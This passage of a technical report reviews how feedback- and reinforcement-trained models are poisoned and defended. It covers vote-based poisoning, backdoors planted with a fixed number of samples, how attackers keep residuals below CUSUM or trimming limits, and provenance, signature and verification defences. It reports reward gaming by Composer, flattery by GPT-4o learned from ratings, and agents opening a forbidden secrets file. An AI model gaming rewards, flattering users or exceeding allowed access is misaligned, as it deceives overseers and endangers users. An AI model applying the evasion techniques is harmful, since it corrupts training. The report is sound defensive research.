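A second flaw was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward did nothing to limit it, and the rate of edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

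Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work in live training than in simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and react badly when the model cheats. That protection depends on users wanting good code, and Jackson and colleagues do not discuss users who give feedback in bad faith. Cursor is also exploring versions of the model for particular organisations. Each person would then supply a larger share of the feedback, although a poisoned version would reach fewer people.

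### What one user can do with votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker with no more access than an ordinary user. The attacker chooses prompts and votes on the answers but can't write the answers, edit the log or see the model's parameters. The prompts sometimes lead the model to give a false answer, which the attacker then upvotes. Every such record is genuine, so a cryptographic signature on it would be valid.

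The attack works only if the model sometimes produces the false answer. GPT-5 did so in 43% of attempts, Qwen 2.5-7B in 47% and Zephyr-7B in 68%. Hillel and colleagues did not train GPT-5 on the resulting votes, so its figure shows only that a much stronger model also produces false answers that an attacker could vote on.

The main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. In most of them, 200 of the 2,000 training records were poisoned, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. The false claims were that a made-up animal exists and that certain dramatic financial events had happened. Another test promoted code that skips a standard security check when connecting to a website.

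| Test | Poisoned records | Share of answers that followed the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up animal, choice of two answers | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts; 5% before |
| False financial news, choice of two answers | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7%; 34% without poison |
| The same, diluted | 100, plus 10,000 ordinary records | 73%; 34% without poison |
| Insecure code, choice of answers | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
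| Insecure code, written freely | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| False factual claims, written freely | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed. An operator who checked each new version only against general benchmarks would have deployed the poisoned one.

In the tests with two choices, a model that guessed would pick the false answer half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% therefore shows that the model no longer favored the true answer, but not that it had learned the false one. The 65% result is better evidence of that. In the financial test, the unpoisoned model already chose the false answer 34% of the time, so the attack added 39 percentage points after dilution.

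When the model had to answer factual questions in its own words, the attack mostly failed. With up to 2,000 poisoned records in 5,000, the model reverted to its original answers. The false claim reached 16% of answers only when 5,000 of 10,000 records were poisoned, and Hillel and colleagues describe that experiment as preliminary. They suggest that overturning a fact the model has already learned is harder than making it favour something it can already do, such as writing code without the security check. That would explain why the code attack worked in free writing with only 200 records. The code result is also more worrying, because a coding assistant's users may not notice a missing check.

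Limiting the attacker to prompts and votes also made the attack less effective. When Hillel and colleagues wrote the false answers directly into the training data, the model chose the false claim in 97% of the two-choice questions and gave it in 93% of its free-form answers.

The training method also mattered. With the same amount of poison, the effect under DPO was 11% in the two-choice test and 5% in free answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but it is much smaller than 51% or 65%. DPO is therefore not immune, but it remains unclear whether the attack would be practical against it.

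The researchers used simulated logs, mixing attacker records they had built with ordinary ones in fixed proportions. The votes did not pass through a commercial service that might filter them, limit how many one account could cast or look for repeated prompts. An attacker who supplies 10% of all feedback is also unrealistic for a large service. The diluted test, at about 1%, is more realistic, but 100 false ratings in a million would make up only 0.01%, and Hillel and colleagues did not test anything near that.

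An operator can replace user votes with verifiable rewards, which a program assigns by checking the answer, for example by running code against tests. However, researchers reported in 2026 that attackers can plant backdoors through this kind of training too.

### Does the number matter, or the share?

Whether 0.01% could be enough depends on how much ordinary feedback dilutes the effect of the poisoned records. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share. They attribute this to the false votes all pushing the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback on other subjects pushes in unrelated directions and cancels little of their effect.

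The best-known evidence for this view comes from backdoors in ordinary language-model training, which doesn't use ratings. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a chosen phrase. With 250 such documents, the backdoor worked in every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

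The same held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, which is closer to learning from users. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a chosen phrase was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. In another test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the safety training that commercial models go through afterwards.

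A backdoor is the easiest case for the attacker because clean data do not contradict it. In the vote-counting example, by contrast, the honest votes were about the same question as the false ones, so when there were ten times as many honest votes, the attacker needed about ten times as many false ones. Both results make sense if the attacker has to outweigh only the clean records that affect the same behaviour.

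*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* supports this reading with a theoretical analysis of an attacker who reverses recorded preferences before DPO training. It uses a simplified model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features. Each record pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the push is stronger when the model gives the recorded preference a lower probability. If that probability is 90%, the true record pushes with a strength of 0.1. The reversed record pushes the other way with a strength of 0.9, so the total change is 1, and the one false record balances nine true ones. If the probability is 50%, both strengths are 0.5 and the total change is again 1. Reversing a record therefore has the same effect whatever probability the model currently assigns, and an attacker can calculate that effect in advance.

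Now imagine a model that already behaves as the attacker wants. The true records would push it away from that behaviour with some total force, written g†. To hold it there, the reversed records have to cancel g†, and each can contribute at most 2β, where β is a DPO setting that controls how closely the model follows the reference model. If the attacker will accept a remaining force of ε,

number of reversals ≥ (‖g†‖ − ε) / 2β

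With β = 0.1, ε = 0 and a total force of 2, the attacker has to reverse at least ten records. The force is a sum over the records, so doubling the number of true records that contradict the attacker's target roughly doubles both the force and the minimum number of reversals. Records on subjects where the target changes nothing cancel one another out, so adding more of them doesn't change the minimum.

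The same paper gives conditions under which no set of K reversals can succeed, and these depend on how similar the records are. Ten reversals that all push the same way have ten times the force of one, but ten that push in unrelated directions have only √10 times, or about 3.2. A log of varied comparisons is therefore harder to manipulate than one full of near-duplicates. In the experiments, the researchers created each target by reversing 7 or 10 records in a real dataset and then checked whether their method could find those records again, so the results do not show how often an attacker could reach a real target.

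An attacker who can add comparisons, as a user can, may have an easier task than one who can only reverse existing ones. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many added comparisons are enough to teach a target policy. Their attacker knows the whole environment and can write any pair of answers, which an ordinary user can't. The number they calculated is an upper limit, although *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes it as the number an attacker needs. A cleverer attack might need fewer, and an attacker needs none if the existing data already favour the target. The limit grows in proportion to the existing data, which may suggest that the attacker's share of the data is what matters, but an upper limit can't establish that.

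Nika and colleagues also prove a lower limit for DPO, but it subtracts the number of existing records, so with a large dataset it falls below zero and rules nothing out. Their comparison of methods suggests that DPO keeps a model closer to its reference than RLHF does when the attacker's target is far away. This fits the weak DPO results of Hillel and colleagues, although they compared DPO with KTO rather than with a reward model.

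In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study a learner that ignores the records whose preference labels could do the most harm if reversed. An attacker can move this learner by a distance at most roughly proportional to the share of reversed records, divided by a measure of how firmly the data determine the model's parameters. When the log contains little evidence, that measure is small, so even a tiny share of reversed records could allow a large change.

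In a service with many users, popular questions are better protected than obscure ones. An attacker who targets answers about a famous company may have to outvote thousands of honest users. If the company is small, the attacker may be the only one rating those answers, and the size of the service then gives little protection.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird species and the answer is a 19th-century name no longer in use. The model then adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael on other subjects. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, in which users with other names asked the same thing and received current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other users.

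The likely reason is that the model cannot tell from the 600 examples alone whether the old-fashioned style belongs to Michael or to questions about birds. With the clean examples, it can rule out the birds, so it connects the style with Michael. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data had to resemble the poison to have this effect, and that unrelated data weakened it. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In a second model, with the same total amount of data, the persona appeared in 77.3% of answers with 600 poisoned examples but only 7.7% with 100.

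These models learned from example answers, so the effect may differ when models learn from votes. But the effect undermines one obvious safety check, training a copy of the model on a suspicious batch to see what happens. In another experiment by the same researchers, with the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor worked best when 30% of the examples were poisoned and did not work at all when all of them were.

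The poisoned share of the data matters more when the attacker only wants to make the model worse in general, because all the clean text then counteracts the poison by teaching the model to write normally. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with a controlled share of random corruption and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage grew as a power of the poisoned share. Simple theories predict a power of 2, so that a tenth of the share would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured powers were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length.

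### What has happened in deployed systems

Sincere ratings can also teach a model bad behavior. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI describing the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI withdrew the update.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI initially explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *expanding on sycophancy*, adds that the update had introduced a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", a passage Willison (2025) highlighted.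 Because OpenAI blamed the combination, its account does not establish how much harm the ratings alone would have done.

Those ratings taught the model to flatter, though no one had to coordinate them and each could truthfully record that somebody liked an answer. A search for suspicious accounts would probably have found nothing. Testing on users was a weak safeguard for a similar reason. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small group and looks at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they use it. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model does well in that test too.

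Some real users reward harmful behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reproduces a logged conversation in which a user responded positively after getting a model to break its safety rules. The user may only have been pleased to get the answer, but a learner that treats approval as reward would reinforce the behaviour whatever the user's motive. The example does not show that anyone trained a model on that conversation.

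Tay, the chatbot whose racist output came up earlier, is the best-known case in which users acted in bad faith. Microsoft released it in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not explain in its apology what the vulnerability was or how Tay learned from conversations. In some of the offensive posts, Tay was repeating users' words on request. Those posts are not evidence of poisoning, because a program can repeat a message without learning from it. Tay may have produced other posts because it had learned from hostile messages, but the public record is not enough to tell.

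Attackers targeted Tay, but there is no clear evidence that they changed its policy. The policies of Composer and GPT-4o did change, but no attackers are known in either case. None of the three cases confirms that users have deliberately poisoned a deployed model through its feedback, as Hillel and colleagues did in simulation. Confirming such a case would require knowing which accounts cast which votes, which votes went into which update, and how the model behaved before and after that update. Usually only the operator could have these records, and only if it had kept them.

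## Can records of origin keep false experience out?

A training record's *provenance* is the history of where it came from and what happened to it before the model learned from it. Proving that users had poisoned a deployed model would require this history for each record. An operator who checks it before training may also keep some false records out. Hashes, signatures and hash chains are the usual tools for protecting provenance.

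A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing one character produces a different hash, and for the functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to create another record with the same hash. If a record's hash is the same today as yesterday, the record has not changed. This check works only if the attacker cannot edit the stored hash. Otherwise, they can change the record and replace its hash with one that matches.

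A signer uses a private key to produce a *digital signature* for a record, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this record, but not who that person was. A copy of a signed record also carries a valid signature, so each record needs a unique number to stop an attacker from submitting it twice.

A *hash chain* covers a whole log by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next:

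h_t = H(h_{t−1} ‖ record_t)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Deleting, editing or moving record 500 changes its hash and every later one. But cutting off the last 100 records leaves a shorter chain that is still consistent. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a log for robots, adds that an attacker who can replace the entire log and every saved checkpoint can calculate a new consistent chain. Detecting this requires something the attacker doesn't control, such as a signature, a remote timestamp or a copy of the latest hash on another system.

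None of these tools establishes that a record is true. A signed, unaltered click record looks the same whether the reader liked the article or someone paid for the click.

### From a click to the learner

Suppose a news site protects its pipeline thoroughly. When the server picks an article, it signs a record of the reader's details, the article, the probability of choosing it and a unique event key. The reader's browser reports the click over an encrypted connection and returns the key, which the site accepts only once. The service that pairs clicks with decisions signs the completed record and adds it to a hash chain. A separate computer stores the latest hash every minute. The learner checks the signatures and the chain before each update.

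The table applies these safeguards to the four attacks from the start of the report.

| Safeguard | Changing a stored 0 to 1 | Adding a visit that never happened | Falsifying a click report on its way | Paying people to click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the decision | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Encrypted report with a single-use key | No effect | No effect | Stops changes on the network, but not by software in the browser | No effect |
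| Signature on the completed record | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Hash chain with an outside copy | Exposes it, even if the attacker has stolen the signing key | Exposes it among older records | No effect | No effect |

The first two columns depend on the learner making the checks. The signatures also depend on the attacker not having the keys, and an intruder who controls the web server can make it sign an invented visit. An attacker who blocks a genuine click also passes the checks, because the pairing service then enters a 0 and signs it.

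Signing data closer to the event leaves fewer chances to alter it before it is signed. If a robot's camera signs each image, malware on the robot's computer cannot alter images unnoticed. But if someone holds a printed patch in front of the lens, the camera will still sign the image.

The operator also has to decide what to do when a check fails. *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks the action records of coding agents so that later edits show. An alarm establishes that a record is inconsistent, but an attacker, a wrong key or a harmless software failure can each cause one. Silently dropping every record that fails could also repeat Cursor's mistake with broken tool calls.

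Government guidance recommends much of this protection. NIST's 2025 report on attacks advises publishers of web-scale datasets to provide hashes, and people who download the data to check them. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends tracking where data comes from, checking hashes in storage and transit, and signing revisions. This advice suits datasets that pass between organisations. A service that learns from its own users also has to deal with the cases in the last two columns of the table, where hashes and signatures offer little protection.

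In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what language-model agents do and found that few reported even basic protections, such as records that would reveal tampering. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed systems that do better.

In offline reinforcement learning, a hash check can detect tampering only in the data it covers. *dataRLsec* (Pandian and Kshetri, 2026) proposes a learner that gives more weight to recorded runs resembling a small, clean reference set. The hash covers the reference set but not the main dataset, where the poison would be. If the stored hash is missing, the procedure computes a new one from whatever reference set it finds, so an attacker who can delete the hash can substitute a different set. As written, the procedure also aborts training when verification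 succeeds, which is presumably a mistake. The paper shows a simulated robot doing worse after poisoning but reports no test of the defence, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

### Records that someone else can recompute

Repeating the step that produced a record is a stronger check than confirming that nobody has edited the record since. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) applies both checks to reinforcement learning. Its ledger stores every transition and policy update in a hash chain, along with hashes of the policy's parameters before and after each update. A separate program then restarts the simulator from the recorded random seed, repeats the recorded actions and checks that every next state and reward matches the record exactly.

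If an attacker replaced a next state before it reached the logger, the chain would preserve the false value. Replaying the step on an untampered copy of the simulator would expose the change, but in an attack like Daze, replaying it on the attacker's own simulator might not.

Liu acknowledges that the ledger cannot prove that the recorder was honest or that the records came from the training run they are attributed to. It also does not recover the gradients or random numbers behind each update. Liu tested it on two small control tasks, with eight training runs on each, but did not try replay on different hardware, where rounding differences could break an exact match. An early version hashed a counter and a label that had no effect on learning, so two runs with identical updates produced different hashes.

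Replay helps in simulators and other settings where a program can reproduce the outcome, but not with clicks on a news site, because a program cannot reproduce a reader's choices from a random seed.

In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) recomputes only the reward. The agent is a language model that carries out computer tasks, and it cannot write to the record that determines its reward. A separate program signs each command and network request before it takes effect, and signs each report from the operating system that a forbidden file was opened. After the task, a verifier with no network access computes the reward from these records and the final state of the services the task involved. Anyone with the signed record can repeat the calculation and detect a later change to the reward.

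Ghosh ran four honest solutions and 40 scripted cheats through the system, which scored every honest solution 1 and every cheat 0. In one task, three Claude 5.5 models had to replace a leaked access key without opening a file that held other services' secrets. They opened the file in 11 of 24 attempts while searching the whole project for the leaked key. A grader that checked only the final state would have missed this. When the instructions repeated the rule and explained that it covered searches, the models opened the file in none of 24 attempts.

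These results come from a test by the developer, Ghosh, who also offers further tasks under a commercial licence. The test covers 40 cheats that an agent might try, but not attacks on the log by an outsider. One cheat scored 1 until Ghosh repaired the grader. Ghosh warns that a model trained against these graders may find holes that ordinary attempts miss.

Ghosh's verifier gives a reward of 0 if the signed record is missing or damaged, so the agent, unlike Composer, gains nothing by breaking its own log. But an attacker who could damage the records of successful attempts would turn their rewards into zeros, which is a form of reward poisoning. Keeping those records and flagging them for investigation would avoid training the agent on either outcome.

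### Experience from strangers' computers

Some projects train on experience that outsiders generate. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning, using answers from computers they did not control. Each contributor ran the current model on assigned questions and returned its answers with a compact proof based on the model's internal calculations.

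A trusted computer redoes those calculations and compares the results with the proof. This check can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, and producing the proofs slowed generation by only about 1%. The comparison reveals whether the contributor used a different or altered model, whereas a signature would only have identified the contributor. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar check in another system.

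Contributors to INTELLECT-2 could not choose their questions. A formula selected the questions using each computer's address, the training step and the computer's number of submissions, and the operator could repeat the selection. The design also lets a verifier check a random sample of submissions. Contributors don't know which ones it will pick, and a failed check brings a penalty. Reported rewards had to stay within set limits, though that check alone would not catch a false reward inside them.

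Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested what a dishonest contributor could do in shared training. The attacker controlled one of four copies of a small language model that exchanged answers to maths or coding problems. The attacker's answers were correct, so they earned the full automatic reward, but they also contained something unwanted. Because the training method applies a single reward to every word in an answer, the other models learned the unwanted part too. In one test, nearly all their answers contained the attacker's phrase within about 40 training steps.

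Blagoev and colleagues tried two filters. One checked whether the current model could plausibly have written each word. The other used a second language model to judge whether the answer was correct and free of malicious content.

| What the attacker tried to teach | Plausible-word filter | Second model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Code that loads an outside library | Stopped it | Stopped it |
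| A false sum | Did not stop it | The habit spread, then faded after about 50 steps |
| Needlessly long answers | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The false sum passed the first filter because the wrong digit was among the model's 50 most likely choices. The long answers were even harder to catch because the attacker had selected them from the model's genuine output, so a proof that the model wrote them would have been valid. Contributors could no longer choose among several genuine answers if the operator assigned the random seeds and every computer produced identical results from the same seed. Blagoev and colleagues suggest this kind of reproducible generation but did not build it.

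Filtering also discarded good data, because the judge accepted only about 75% of correct reference solutions. A larger judge accepted 96% of them but also accepted 37% of the answers containing the irrelevant phrase. None of the attacks was designed to evade the filters, so an attacker who tried to might succeed more often than the table suggests.

Assigning questions may be a more reliable protection than inspecting answers. When each computer chose its own questions, the false-sum attack still worked well with a small share of dishonest computers. When every computer answered the same questions, in a test of the irrelevant-phrase attack, the attack failed once that share was very low. Because the two tests used different attacks, they don't isolate the effect of assigning questions. But honest answers to the same question give the learner something to compare with the poisoned one.

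In federated learning, contributors train on their own devices and send in model updates instead of records. Existing defences discard updates that differ too much from the others, or shrink them to limit their influence. These defences would let the operator of a reinforcement learner exclude a contributor without seeing its log. But honest contributors may work in very different environments, and the only robot on icy ground will send unusual updates even if its log is accurate.

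### Signed experience in a shared store

A system that pools experience from many agents can also judge each agent by what it has submitted over time. *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) studies language-model agents that sign a record of each completed task and upload it to a common store. A server compares records of the same task and filters out those whose outcomes or content don't fit with the others. If an agent repeatedly submits such records, the server gives its later ones less weight. The server turns the accepted records into workflows, which are step-by-step plans for other agents to follow.

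An attacker might take over the server and rewrite the plans. Agents therefore download some of the signed records behind each plan, check the signatures, and use a language model to judge whether each step agrees with the records. They accept a step only if a large enough share of the records supports it. The attacker cannot sign for honest agents, so it cannot alter their records to fit a rewritten plan.

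Without this protection, altered plans reduced agents' accuracy by up to 73 percentage points. The check detected 79.97% of altered plans on average. On a mixed set of tasks, its F1 score was 85.26%, compared with 58.04% for the best alternative. F1 combines the share of altered plans that a check catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

That score depends on how common altered plans are, and judging from the published figures, they made up nearly two thirds of the mixed set. The check also rejected 14.6% of the valid plans. In a store of 10,000 plans with 100 altered ones, it would catch about 80 of the altered plans and reject roughly 1,440 valid ones, so about 95% of the plans it rejected would be valid.

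The initial screening of uploads classified 92.78% of records correctly, only slightly better than the 90% that accepting everything would have scored, since 90% of the test records were valid. On programming tasks, its accuracy was 89.37%, slightly worse than accepting everything.

Li, Chen and Li assume that honest agents produced most of the records behind any plan. They leave open what happens when attackers control more agents or slowly learn to imitate genuine records. No agent updated its policy in these tests, so the detection rate does not measure how much poisoning the method would prevent during reinforcement learning.

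A signature can also give new records an authority that their sources lack. If an agent distils a poisoned record into a skill, as in SkillJack, and then signs that skill, the signature is valid. *MutMem* (2026), which signs changes to an agent's stored memory, describes a related system, MemLineage, that tracks which records each memory came from. MemLineage stops untrusted records from justifying sensitive actions, even after the agent has rewritten them.

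### Judging a source by its effect

A record's origin can help show whether it is false, because an attacker usually controls only some of the sources. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) group records by a feature such as the device or account that supplied them. They train one model on all the data and another without one group, then compare the two on a small set of trusted records. If the model trained without the group does better, they remove the group and move on to the next.

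The earlier example with actions A and B shows why grouping helps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A's true reward is 1.0, and B's is 0.6. Three devices each supply 30 true records of A, and a fourth supplies 70 forged records that give A a reward of 0.

| Data left out | Average reward for A | Agent's choice | Result on trusted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90/160 = 0.563 | B | 0.6 |
| One forged record | 90/159 = 0.566 | B | 0.6 |
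| One honest device | 60/130 = 0.462 | B | 0.6 |
| The fourth device | 90/90 = 1.0 | A | 1.0 |

Testing the records one at a time finds nothing, because the other 69 zeros still mislead the agent. Testing them by device exposes the attack and takes four extra training runs instead of 160.

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on classifiers, using simulated devices that each supplied either only true records or only poisoned ones. In one test, two of twelve devices were dishonest, and the attack reduced accuracy by about 20% on average. The method began to help once it had 120 trusted records and filtered almost perfectly with 280. In another test, with 50 records per device and 10% of devices dishonest, accuracy was slightly lower with the method (83.4%) than with no defence (85.8%), probably because each mistake discarded all of an honest device's records.

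Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for operators with no trusted data. It evaluates each source by its effect on predictions about the other sources' records, so a source's own records cannot count in its favor. In a small simulation, removing the poisoned source from training appeared to reduce accuracy from 82% to 78% when its records stayed in the test set. Removing them from the test set too raised accuracy to 93%. Dishonest sources could still collude to make one another appear reliable, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

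The method would take much more work for a reinforcement learner. Each comparison requires training a new policy, and testing the policy may mean running it in the environment. Results also vary between training runs, so each comparison needs repeated runs. Suppose a source's poison reduces the return by 100, while identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 200. With *n* runs that include the source and *n* that leave it out, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 200√(2/n). A drop of 100 is twice that error when *n* is 32. With 1,000 sources, the operator would need more than 32,000 training runs, and a cut-off at two standard errors would still wrongly flag about 23 honest sources by chance.

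Removing a source from an online learner's log does not undo its influence either, because the remaining records still reflect what the poisoned agent chose to do. The comparison also misses a backdoor if the trusted tests never contain the signal that triggers it.

### Checking a few records against the truth

Sometimes an operator can pay to check what really happened, as when a shop rings a customer to confirm an order. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, calculate how many such checks a learner needs in a bandit problem. Their attacker sees every choice the learner makes and can change every reported reward to any value between 0 and 1. The learner can obtain the true reward in any round it chooses.

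Their simplest method verifies every reward during a trial period, until the learner is almost certain which action is best. It then takes that action in every remaining round and ignores the reported rewards, so further falsification has no effect. The expected number of checks is at most of the order

Σ log T / Δ²

T is the number of rounds, and Δ is the gap in average reward between the best action and another action. The sum covers all the other actions. With a million rounds and the gap of 0.4 between A and B, the expression equals about 86, before a constant factor. With a gap of 0.01, it is about 138,000. Rangi and colleagues also prove that the number of checks must grow at least as fast as log T for the learner to keep its regret as low as it would be without an attack.

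A fixed number of checks offers less protection. With B checks across K actions, the learner cannot reliably distinguish average rewards that differ by less than about √(K/B), so it can lose that much reward in every round by choosing the wrong action. For two actions, 10,000 checks and a million rounds, the possible loss is about 14,000, again ignoring a constant factor. This applies when the attacker can falsify any number of rewards.

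The learner can do better if the attacker's total corruption C is limited and the attacker must choose its changes before seeing the learner's action. Another of their methods then keeps the extra regret to roughly the smaller of C and T/√B, ignoring logarithms and the effect of the number of actions. Without verified rewards, a learner cannot avoid a loss that grows in proportion to C.

Rangi and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with several states to future work. A learner in that setting might have to verify next states as well as rewards, and some important states may come up too rarely to check often. The trial-period method also relies on rewards staying the same over time. Readers' interests change, so a news site would have to keep repeating the trial.

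Checking works best when a record contains a claim that someone can prove or disprove. An expert could establish that the animal in Hillel and colleagues' experiment does not exist and reject the votes for it. A paid click is harder to check because it did happen, and confirming it does not show why the reader clicked.

### Many accounts, or one patient one

An attacker can weaken all source-based methods by opening more accounts. In the example with actions A and B, suppose the 70 forged zeros come from 14 accounts with five each. Leaving out any one of these accounts raises A's average only to 90/155, or 0.581, so the agent still chooses B and the test flags none of them. Measuring the error in A's estimate instead of the agent's choice would detect this small improvement, but in noisy data, leaving out an honest source would make a difference just as small.

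Grouping by something harder to multiply than accounts may help. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest features such as location and firmware version (the release of a device's built-in software), as well as accounts. If the 14 accounts used the same payment card, grouping by card would put the 70 zeros back in one group. But careful attackers can use different cards, and honest people often share a network or a device model.

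Another defense is to require substantial resources for each identity. A contributor to INTELLECT-2 needed suitable hardware and had to run the model to produce an acceptable answer, so a thousand fake contributors would have required a great deal of computation. Giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up, however, takes almost no effort. The chatbot's operator could give new accounts less weight, but honest newcomers would also have less influence, and an attacker could open accounts early and wait.

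Signatures make random checks more effective when the attacker uses few accounts. If one account submits 100 false records and the operator verifies 5% of all records, the chance of missing every false one is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An operator who finds one has reason to set aside every record with the same signature. If 100 accounts submit one false record each, the same checks find about five of them, and the other 95 stay in the log.

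A single user who appears honest can be just as difficult to handle. An account with 990 true records and 10 false ones has about a 60% chance of passing the same 5% check. Excluding the account from training might even make the policy worse, because the learner would lose 990 true records.

An operator with a limited number of checks could target them instead of sampling at random. For example, the operator could verify a larger share of the heavily weighted clicks on articles that the current policy does not favour, and of the ratings on subjects where only a few accounts supply the evidence.

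## Can poisoned records be recognised because they look unusual?

Checks on origin let false records through when the source appears honest. An operator can also use anomaly detection, which examines each record's contents and sets aside those that do not fit normal behaviour. This can work against an attacker nobody has identified, but it needs a reliable picture of what is normal and fails if the poisoned records fit that picture.

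### Comparing a record with a prediction

A range check, such as accepting only rewards between 0 and 1, catches impossible values. To catch a value that is possible but wrong, a detector needs a prediction to compare it with. The prediction comes from a reference model, which has learned from trusted data what each action usually leads to. The gap between the prediction and the record is the *residual*:

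e = ‖s′ − P(s, a)‖

P(s, a) is the next state the model predicts, s′ is the one in the log, and the bars stand for the distance between them. The reward residual is the difference between the predicted and recorded rewards.

Suppose a warehouse robot drives forward for one second and the model predicts that it will move 1.00 metres. If the logged distance is 1.03, the residual is 0.03. If it is 1.60, the residual is 0.60, and a detector with a limit of 0.20 flags the record.

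Residuals are much less useful for clicks. If an article has a 2% chance of a click, the predicted reward is 0.02 and every click, genuine or paid for, has a residual of 0.98. The operator has to look at totals instead. In 1,000 views the article should get about 20 clicks, give or take four or five. Ten paid clicks would raise that to about 30, a total that will sometimes occur by chance on a site with hundreds of articles.

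An attacker who knows the limit can keep every residual below it. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, catches some of these attacks by adding up small excesses over time:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m − κ)

Here x_t is the residual of record *t*, m is the typical residual in clean data, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at 0 and never falls below it. The detector raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. In this example, m is 0.10, κ is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.15. The last four records are false.

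| Record | Residual | Residual − m − κ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 4 (false) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 (false) | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 6 (false) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 7 (false) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

No residual reaches 0.20, but the seventh record triggers the alarm. The attacker could avoid the alarm by keeping every residual below 0.12, so that S never grows, or by spreading the false records out. A single false record with a residual of 0.16 adds 0.04 to S, and the next two ordinary records bring S back to 0.

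In *trimming*, the learner repeatedly drops a fixed share of the records, those with the largest residuals, and trains on the rest, without needing an alarm. The operator has to guess how much of the data is false. Guessing too low leaves false records in, and guessing too high throws away good ones.

A related method drops the largest values when it combines reports from many sources. *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) describes tests of this method at the security company F-Secure, on a system that learned which program launches are normal from counts submitted by 3,149 computers. Dropping the largest 10% of counts for each kind of launch did not stop an attack from one dishonest computer, because the attacker had chosen launches that at most five honest computers reported, which left too few counts to trim. Dropping the largest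 50% worked against one attacker but failed against ten, and it also changed the system's ratings of many harmless launches. An attacker can therefore escape trimming by targeting something rare.

### Why a learning agent is a hard case

A reinforcement learner is supposed to find new situations. The reference model predicts badly where it had little data, so true records of these situations also have large residuals. If a filter drops a robot's first records of an icy floor, the robot cannot learn from them how to handle ice.

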